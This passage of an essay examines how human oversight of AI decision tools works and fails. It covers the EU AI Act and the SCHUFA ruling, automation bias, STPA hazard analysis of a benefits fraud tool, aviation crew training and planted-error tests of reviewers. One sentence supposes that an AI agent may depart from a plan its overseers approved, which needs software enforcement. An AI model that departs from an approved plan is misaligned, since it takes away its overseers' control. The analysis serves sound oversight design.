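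Deployers must keep the system's automatic logs for at least six months, or longer if the system's purpose calls for it. Six months would be too short for loan decisions, because borrowers can take years to default. Banks must keep the logs with the records that financial law already requires, so in practice they may keep them longer.

None of these duties applies yet. They were due to take effect on 2 August 2026, but in July the EU postponed them, partly because the technical standards were late. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems used in sensitive areas such as lending and hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that already need an outside safety assessment. The wording of Articles 14 and 26 has not changed.

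A system already on the market before the relevant date falls under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, except that systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030. A private bank could therefore install a scoring model in November 2027 and avoid these duties as long as it made no significant changes. The same regulation also weakened a general duty to train staff in AI. Organisations must now support their staff's AI literacy but need not guarantee that anyone reaches a particular level.

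### Can a court enforce awareness?

Laux and Ruschemeier (2025) write in *Automation Bias in the AI Act* that Article 14 appears to be the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias. They argue that the provision will be hard to enforce.

One problem is that it puts the duty on the provider, who controls only some of the causes. A provider can change the screen and the instructions, but the deployer decides how many cases a clerk has to review in an hour. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that deployers should share the duty, which is a plausible reading of Article 26, though the article does not state it explicitly. They also see a considerable risk that providers will only tell users that automation bias exists. Skitka's experiments suggest that telling them would do little to reduce it.

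Proving a violation is difficult too. Awareness is a state of mind, and one wrong decision does not prove automation bias, because the clerk may have read the file and misjudged it. Evidence of bias usually requires many decisions. A log of one clerk approving 400 files in two seconds each, for example, would be much better evidence than one bad loan. Laux and Ruschemeier expect courts to rely on expert witnesses, who could examine the information staff received and the times recorded for their decisions.

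Often there is no agreed right answer to compare the decision with. In an example that Laux and Ruschemeier discuss, a provider considers a hiring system fair if it selects women at a rate at least 80 per cent of the rate for men. The system picks three of ten women and four of ten men, a ratio of 75 per cent. The overseer might still judge the selection fair, and EU discrimination law does not bind them to the provider's threshold. A court would struggle to say whether the overseer had relied too much on the machine.

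Laux and Ruschemeier want the technical standards for the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI. They suggest that testing each oversight arrangement would give the best evidence, but doubt that lawmakers will require anything so expensive. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) describes the definition of "effective" oversight as an unsolved problem.

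### When a score is already the decision

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), *Automated individual decision-making, including profiling*, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. There are exceptions for contracts, consent and decisions that a law authorises with suitable safeguards.

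In December 2023, the Court of Justice of the European Union limited organisations' ability to avoid this rule by having a person make the final decision. The case, *OQ v Land Hessen*, is usually called the SCHUFA case after the German credit agency involved. A lender had refused someone a loan after SCHUFA supplied a poor score. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and that its clients made the decisions.

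The court ruled that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. The German court that referred the case had found that a poor score almost always led to a refusal. The judges were also concerned that the applicant could not get an explanation of the score if only the lender's refusal counted as a decision. The lender did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score, and SCHUFA would not have to explain it.

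The ruling fits the EDPS's view of operators who accept whatever the machine produces. It also counteracts the moral crumple zone, because the company that produces the score cannot shift all responsibility to the clerk who receives it. Laux and Ruschemeier conclude that a bank could meet every oversight duty in the AI Act and still be making automated decisions under the GDPR.

The ruling does not specify how strongly a lender must rely on a score. Frequent agreement with the score would not by itself prove that the clerk had stopped checking, just as a high approval rate would not prove this about someone supervising a coding agent.

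### Green's case against oversight rules

Ben Green argues in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021, revised 2022) that oversight rules may do more harm than good if people cannot do what the rules assume. Of the 41 policies Green examined, some restrict decisions made solely by machines, some emphasise that officials may overrule the algorithm, and some require "meaningful" human input. All of them assume that people can oversee algorithms effectively, and Green concludes from the research that people mostly can't.

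On this view, having an official sign off on each decision makes a flawed tool look safe. An agency can then adopt a tool it would otherwise have to reject, and both the agency and the vendor can blame the official when the tool does harm. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, sees a similar assumption in current US policy, where human review is quickly becoming the default safeguard for AI in government.

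Green proposes that, before adopting an algorithm, an agency should have to justify using one at all and provide evidence that the proposed form of oversight works. The public could then examine the case, and the agency could go ahead only after democratic approval.

Green's premise is somewhat too strong, because reviewers do catch some errors, about a third of them in the dermatology experiment. But the share varies so much between tasks that an agency cannot know the share its own reviewers catch without measuring it, which supports Green's proposal.

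A more serious objection is that the proposal favours existing practice. Officials who decide without an algorithm also make mistakes, and nobody requires them to prove their accuracy first. If an agency had to meet a high standard only for the new tool, it might keep a worse system. A fairer test would compare the tool and its reviewers with the agency's current process, as the Swedish screening trial did.

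### Human review as a right of appeal

There is a good case for letting people appeal to a human, even if routine review catches few errors. Where the GDPR allows an automated decision because of a contract or consent, the person affected can demand human intervention, express their point of view and contest the decision. An appeal also gives them someone who must listen and give reasons, which many people would value even if the reviewer were no more accurate than the machine.

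Appeals avoid some of the problems of routine review. The applicant may supply facts the model never had, and errors make up a larger share of the cases the reviewer sees. Suppose a bank refuses 1,000 people, 50 of them wrongly. If 60 per cent of those 50 and 10 per cent of the other 950 appeal, the reviewer gets 125 cases, of which 30 are errors. Errors are then nearly one in four of the reviewer's cases, compared with one in twenty of all refusals, and the reviewer has an eighth as many files to read.

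The other 20 people the bank wrongly refused never appeal, perhaps because they don't know they can or lack the time or confidence. Nobody appeals when the bank grants a loan it should have refused, either. Appeals therefore cannot replace checks on the whole system.

For an appeal to work, the reviewer must also be willing to consider that the machine was wrong and be able to get the records needed to check. The subpostmasters had a hearing before a judge, far more than most people get when a bank refuses them a loan, but the court began by presuming that Horizon was right.

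## How should human oversight of AI be designed and tested?

An overseer needs both power and knowledge. In the Horizon cases, the subpostmasters who knew that the figures were wrong could not change them, and the courts, which could, did not have the records. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024), in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, argue that an effective overseer also needs self-control and fitting intentions.

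### What an overseer needs

Suppose a benefits agency uses an AI tool to rank claims by fraud risk. The tool recommends paying each claim or sending it for a fraud check, and a reviewer confirms or changes each recommendation.

| Condition | Meaning | How the agency's reviewer could lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Causal power | Being able to change the outcome | The payment system suspends the claim before the reviewer sees it |
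| Epistemic access | Knowing enough about the situation and the options | The screen shows a rank but not the documents behind it |
| Self-control | Being able to choose an action and carry it out | After five hours of similar files, the reviewer's attention drifts |
| Fitting intentions | Wanting to reduce the risk, with due regard to other interests | The reviewer earns a bonus for clearing files quickly |

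Power, knowledge and self-control are also the usual conditions for holding someone morally responsible, so an organisation that denies its reviewers any of these has weak grounds for blaming them. People seem to sense this. In the *Don't blame me* (2026) experiment, participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable than those who had one, and saw a weaker link between their actions and a drone crash.

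A measure that helps meet one condition for effective oversight can undermine another. For example, requiring reviewers to justify overruling the tool may help them know the file better but make them less willing to overrule. Combining two jobs can also give a person conflicting aims. A recruiter who has to hire the best candidates and also watch for unfairness may overlook an unfair result if correcting it means interviewing people who look weaker on paper.

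Sterz and colleagues deliberately leave open how much power or knowledge is enough, because it depends on the task. A reviewer could therefore nominally meet all four conditions and still miss a third of the errors. Gaube and colleagues, who include two of the 2024 researchers, instead judge oversight by how far it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. They also divide the knowledge condition into three questions: whether the overseer has the relevant information, notices it and interprets it correctly. This division is useful because a missing document calls for better data, an overlooked one for a better screen, and a misunderstood one for training.

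Besides real-time and systemic oversight, their framework has a compliance layer, in which someone enforces laws and contracts. They turned the framework into a template and tried it on four uses of AI, including hiring. When they wrote down who was responsible for what, they found that the hiring system had two official overseers, each of whom might leave a problem to the other. The template can therefore expose a gap in oversight, but nobody has yet tested whether organisations that use it have fewer accidents.

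### A hazard analysis in four steps

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) is a method for finding such gaps before a system goes into use. Its developer, Nancy Leveson, treats safety as a problem of control instead of broken parts. Leveson's *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* illustrates the difference with the 2014 explosion at Shell's chemical plant in Moerdijk, the Netherlands. The safety devices there worked as designed, so an engineer who tested each one for faults would have found nothing wrong. But one of them closed the exhaust system to keep liquid out, which also trapped gas, and the pressure rose until the reactor exploded.

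Fraud detection needs this kind of analysis too. From 2013 to 2015, Michigan's unemployment agency used software to accuse people of fraud. The state later reviewed 62,784 of these findings and concluded that 85 per cent of those made by the software alone were wrong, as were 44 per cent of those involving staff. The two groups of cases may have differed, so the gap does not measure what staff contributed, but the 44 per cent error rate shows that human involvement clearly did not make the process safe.

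The benefits agency in the example handles 10,000 claims a month. The tool sends 240 of them for fraud checks, 80 wrongly, and recommends paying another 20 that are fraudulent. That makes 100 errors, or 1 per cent of claims. When a claim goes for a check, payment stops until an investigator clears it.

**The first step is to identify losses and hazards.** A loss is an outcome the agency wants to prevent, such as an eligible family going without money or a fraudster receiving it. A hazard is a state of the system that leads to a loss if other conditions are bad enough. MIT OpenCourseWare's *Systems Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA)* stresses that designers can control hazards even when they can't control those conditions. The agency can't control when a family's rent is due, but it can prevent unjustified suspensions, suspensions that nobody lifts, and fraudulent claims being paid without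 review.

**Step 2: the control structure.** The analysts list everyone and everything that makes decisions, along with what each controls and what feedback each receives.

| Controller | Controls | Learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Managers | The threshold for fraud checks, and reviewers' caseload and targets | Monthly totals |
| Data team | The model and its updates | Results of fraud checks |
| Tool | The recommendation on each claim | The claim form, and tax and address records |
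| Reviewer | Whether a claim goes to payment or to a check | The tool's rank and the claimant's file |
| Investigator | Whether a suspended payment resumes | Documents and interviews |

The reviewer never hears what the investigator found, and the data team never learns which frauds the tool missed because nobody investigates the claims that go straight to payment.

In step 3, the analysts identify unsafe control actions by asking how each controller's actions could cause a hazard. The MIT notes distinguish four ways this can happen, and recommend stating who acts or fails to act, what the action is, and in what circumstances it is unsafe.

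| Problem | By the tool | By the reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| A necessary action is missing | Does not recommend a check when payslips are forged | Does not overrule a check when the file explains the mismatch |
| An action is wrong in the circumstances | Recommends a check when it has confused two people with the same name | Confirms a check without having opened the file |
| The timing or order is wrong | Ranks a claim before the latest documents are in the record | Overrules a check after the rent is due |
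| The action ends too soon or lasts too long | Keeps flagging a claimant whom an investigator has cleared | Leaves a claim on hold after the missing document has arrived |

*STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) suggests that errors of timing and duration may be particularly hard to manage with AI because people and machines work at different speeds. If the tool could suspend payments directly, it could stop all 240 within a second. A reviewer who spent two minutes on each would need eight hours.

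In step 4, the analysts work out why each unsafe action might happen, such as a reviewer confirming a fraud check even though the file contains an innocent explanation. They then turn the causes into requirements.

| Possible cause | Requirement |
|---|---|
| The reviewer thinks a high rank is itself evidence of fraud | The screen must show which mismatch raised the rank, and how often such mismatches turn out to be fraud |
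| The explanation is in a document three clicks away | The screen must show the claimant's documents beside the mismatch |
| The reviewer never learns how checks end | The investigator's finding must go back to the reviewer |
| Confirming takes one click, while overruling takes a written justification | Both must take the same effort |
| Managers expect 60 files an hour | Managers must set the caseload from tests of how many errors reviewers catch |

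An inspector can check whether the agency has met each of these. Nobody could check a requirement that reviewers "remain vigilant".

Leveson's best evidence for STPA is a comparison at a fertiliser plant. A team of experts had examined the plant with HAZOP, the process industry's usual method, in which engineers consider deviations such as "no flow". They recommended 436 actions but missed a flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team that knew nothing of the fire found the flaw with less than half the people and time. But the comparison covered only one plant, and it favoured STPA because HAZOP was already known to have failed there. Leveson also calls for more comparisons.

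*From Hazard Identification to Controller Design* (2025) describes STPA as labour-intensive and dependent on experts. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) recommends that AI companies try it on a narrow problem first, and estimates that someone who already works in system safety could learn it within a few weeks. STPA identifies ways oversight can fail but not how often those failures happen, which the agency still has to measure.

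### Design choices and their costs

**Reversible actions and delays.** The agency could give claimants ten days to respond before it suspends a payment. Suppose the delay costs 300 dollars for each of the 160 real frauds among the 240 checks, or 48,000 dollars a month. If all 80 innocent claimants can clear up the problem in time, the delay is worthwhile when a wrong suspension does more than 600 dollars' worth of harm. An AI agent could hold its emails in an outbox for an hour, or move files to a recoverable folder instead of deleting them. The evidence for delays is mostly indirect, from research on how long people need to take over. A delay helps only if someone can use it, and nobody could use Uber's one-second wait before braking.

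**Reviewing plans instead of steps.** Users of Claude Code seem to read plans more carefully than single commands. Lehle and Kaesmayr (2026), in *To Boldly Go Where AI Must Not Go Alone*, go further with software that stops at certain points until a person has written or approved something, such as the definitions that an AI will use to sort interview material. At the benefits agency, a person might have to approve the data sources and the threshold before the tool could rank any claims. Lehle and Kaesmayr have not tested whether requiring these decisions improves results. Because an agent may depart from an approved plan, software also has to enforce the plan's limits. Mitchell and colleagues recommend such limits and suggest showing related actions together once the agent has finished a unit of work. This makes a harmful combination easier to notice, but the review comes too late for actions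 that can't be undone.

Sterz and colleagues describe an alternative to raising the alarm threshold. The model produces a set of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability, such as 95 per cent. The software acts on the answer if there is only one, and a person chooses if there are several. In certain tasks, people made more accurate decisions when they had to choose from the set. As with other ways of sorting cases by confidence, nobody reviews the cases where the model is confident but wrong. The 95 per cent is also only an average, and it no longer holds if new cases differ from those used to calibrate the model.

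**Limits on caseload.** Faas, Kerstan and colleagues (2025), in *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI*, gave experts in psychology and computer science 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 test answers, or about 15 seconds for each. Participants often tried to check them all, and found this ineffective and frustrating. The study recorded participants' opinions but not how many errors they caught at different speeds, which a manager would need to know to set a caseload limit. The staffing cost is easier to calculate, because halving the number of cases per hour doubles the staff hours needed. If the agency sets a limit without hiring anyone, claimants wait longer.

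Reviewers could practice without the tool by judging one claim in twenty before seeing its recommendation. At ten minutes each, 500 such claims a month would take 83 hours. The evidence that experienced reviewers lose skill by relying on a tool is weak, so the main benefit for them may be a record of how well they judge alone. New reviewers need the practice more. If the tool is usually better than they are, they should see its recommendation before making the final decision, so that claimants aren't harmed by their mistakes.

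**Authority to stop.** Sterz and colleagues warn against "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. Few reviewers would press even a working button if stopping the tool left 10,000 people unpaid. The agency therefore needs a fallback, such as paying all claims provisionally, and staff need to practise switching to it. Some stops will turn out to be unnecessary, and reviewers will use their authority only if managers don't punish them for those stops.

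### What aviation did

Airlines had to deal with crew members who noticed a danger but did not stop it. In December 1978, a United Airlines crew circled near Portland, Oregon, working on a landing-gear problem until the aircraft ran out of fuel and crashed, killing ten people. Investigators found that the captain had not responded properly to the crew's remarks about fuel, and that the other two crew members had not made their concern clear enough. In 1981, United introduced what became crew resource management. It trains captains to ask for and listen to objections, and junior crew to state them plainly.

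Eduardo Salas and colleagues reviewed 58 studies of this training in 2001. Crews generally liked it, learned from it and behaved better in simulators, but the studies could not establish whether it prevented accidents, because fatal crashes are too rare and too many other things about flying changed at the same time.

Aviation also learned to collect reports of near misses. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly missed the same mountain after misunderstanding the same kind of instruction. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's. In 1976, the US aviation regulator and NASA set up a confidential reporting system. NASA, which has no power to punish pilots, removes names from the reports. The regulator waives penalties for most unintentional violations if the person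 who committed them reports them within ten days, though not for crimes or accidents.

Crew training applies only partly to AI. It depends on two or more people who can each read the instruments and speak up, but a benefits reviewer often works alone with the tool. An agency could let reviewers consult a colleague on doubtful claims and teach them how to challenge a manager's targets, but this training cannot make the tool flag uncertainty it does not detect.

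Incident reporting should transfer better from aviation, since thousands of organisations may use the same model and could learn from one report. But a reviewer who approves a wrong recommendation may never find out, whereas a pilot who nearly hits a mountain usually does, so agencies would have to tell reviewers how their cases ended. An AI company may also replace a model within months, while a report about an aircraft type stays useful for decades. Each report would therefore have to record the model's version and what the reviewer saw on screen. Even then, voluntary reports could not show how often errors occur, because nobody knows how many go unreported.

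### Measuring reviewers with planted errors

Airports have a more direct way to measure how many problems people miss. Threat image projection software adds a stored X-ray image of a gun, knife or bomb to the image of a real passenger's bag and records whether the screener reports it. This is a seeded-error test, in which someone plants known errors among real cases. The software also gives screeners practice and feedback that they would otherwise seldom get, because real bombs are rare.

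In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022) report that screeners at one European airport caught 88 per cent of the threat images planted in X-ray scans of baggage. Fifty-one screeners rated 600 of these images, and about 34 per cent contained a visible flaw or an implausible scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was only 8 per cent when the threat was in a bag or suitcase rather than among loose items in a tray. Screeners who learn to recognise pasted images may score well without getting better at finding guns.

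The US Transportation Security Administration (TSA) requires managers to check these scores every month and retrain screeners who fall below a target, according to *Aviation Security*, a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). But HSToday quotes the GAO's finding that airports' reports of the scores were incomplete every year from 2009 to 2014, partly because of incompatible software. An agency that plants errors also has to make sure someone collects the results.

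The TSA also tests the whole checkpoint, including scanners and searches, by sending people through with prohibited items in about 6,500 covert tests a year. In 2015, ABC News reported that undercover testers from the Department of Homeland Security had got prohibited items through in 67 of 70 attempts. The testers were trying to exploit weaknesses in the whole system, so that figure is not comparable with scores on X-ray images. It shows, however, that good scores on planted images do not guarantee a secure checkpoint.

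Suppose the benefits agency plants 60 wrong recommendations among a month's 10,000 claims, and reviewers catch 45 of them, or 75 per cent (95 per cent confidence interval about 63 to 84 per cent). If they catch the real errors at the same rate, about 25 of the 100 get through, though the number could plausibly be anywhere from 16 to 37. At two minutes a case, the review takes 333 staff hours a month, which is the work of a little over two full-time employees and about four and a half hours for each real error caught.

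The catch rate alone can be misleading because reviewers may also change recommendations that were right. If they did so for only 1 per cent of the 9,900 correct ones, they would add 99 errors while removing 75, and the agency would be better off without the reviewers. To check for this, the agency could have a second person re-examine every recommendation that reviewers changed, which would be fewer than 200 cases a month.

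The other problem is that planted errors may be easier to catch than real ones. Suppose 30 of the 60 planted errors were mismatched names, of which reviewers caught 28, and 30 were misread employment histories, of which they caught 17. If four out of five real errors are misread employment histories, reviewers catch only about 64 per cent of real errors, and 36 in every 100 get through instead of 25. The agency should therefore base its planted errors on mistakes that appeals and investigations have uncovered. It also has to use fictitious claimants, or remove the errors before they affect anyone's payments.

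Planted errors let managers watch their staff closely, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that employers may use such data for performance reviews. Staff would then have a reason to learn to spot the tests. Using the scores mainly to adjust caseloads, breaks and screens would reduce that risk.

### When to redesign, and when not to use the tool

The agency should decide what result it needs before running the test. Suppose it will accept at most 20 undetected errors a month, which means reviewers must catch at least 80 per cent. If they catch 45 of 60 planted errors, the result is inconclusive because the interval extends to 84 per cent. If the agency plants 60 errors a month for five months and reviewers still catch 75 per cent, the interval ends just below 80 per cent, so the arrangement has failed.

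To find out what to change, the agency could run a second test with similar planted errors and no time limit. If reviewers now catch 95 per cent, they need a smaller caseload. If they still catch 75 per cent, more staff would not help, because they lack information or knowledge. If the catch rate is good in the morning and poor in the afternoon, they need breaks or a change of task. If reviewers catch the errors but the payments stop anyway, the fault is in the payment system.

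If reviewers with the full file and plenty of time still cannot tell right recommendations from wrong ones, redesigning the review will not make it an adequate safeguard. The agency should then use the tool only if it is accurate enough without review, or if claimants can easily get its mistakes reversed. It should also drop the tool if the tool and its reviewers together do more harm than the process they replaced. It might still use the software for something less risky, such as telling claimants that a document is missing.

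### Should people approve routine outputs at all?

Some researchers want to replace routine human approval with automatic checks, some want to strengthen it, and others want people to audit the whole system instead.

The best evidence for automatic checks is the experiment with planted commands, in which a classifier stopped many more of the dangerous commands than people did. Faas and colleagues also take a conceptual argument from Baum and Laux, that a person who must approve every output is part of the process that produces it, and provides no oversight if they approve routinely. But an automatic check can apply only the rules or patterns it has. It may detect that two addresses differ but be unable to find out that the claimant has just fled a violent partner.

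A reviewer could find that out with a phone call, which is a good reason to strengthen human review instead of abolishing it. Mitchell and colleagues recommend combining several measures, including enforced breaks, task rotation, and keeping the reviewer's job separate from that of anyone who benefits from an approval. Giving every case enough time is difficult. At ten minutes a claim instead of two, the agency would need 1,667 hours a month.

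Lehle and Kaesmayr doubt that training or better screens can make up for people's failing vigilance, which is a reason to have people set the rules and audit the results. If auditors examined 500 random claims a month for 20 minutes each, the work would take 167 hours, half as long as the routine review. They would find about five errors a month, too few to judge any one month by but enough over a year to reveal a pattern, such as errors concentrated among people who have recently moved. Correcting that pattern would help every later claimant. But the auditors would miss about 95 of each month's 100 errors, so this works only if most errors are easy to reverse.

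The agency can oversee different claims in different ways. Automatic checks and a monthly audit suit the 9,760 claims that the tool recommends paying, because only 20 are errors and the agency may be able to recover the money. Of the 240 claims that the tool sends for fraud checks, 80 are sent wrongly, and each of these errors can leave a family without money. A reviewer could spend half an hour on each of the 240, which would take 120 hours a month. Errors would make up a third of the claims reviewed, which should make them easier to catch than if they were rare.

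With the audit, this comes to 287 hours, less than the 333 for approving everything. If reviewers had been catching 75 per cent of both kinds of error, the agency would now pay about 14 more fraudulent claims a month. But if the longer reviews caught 90 per cent of the wrong fraud checks, the number of innocent people whose payments stopped would fall from 20 to 8. The agency can plant errors among the 240 to test whether the longer reviews catch that many.
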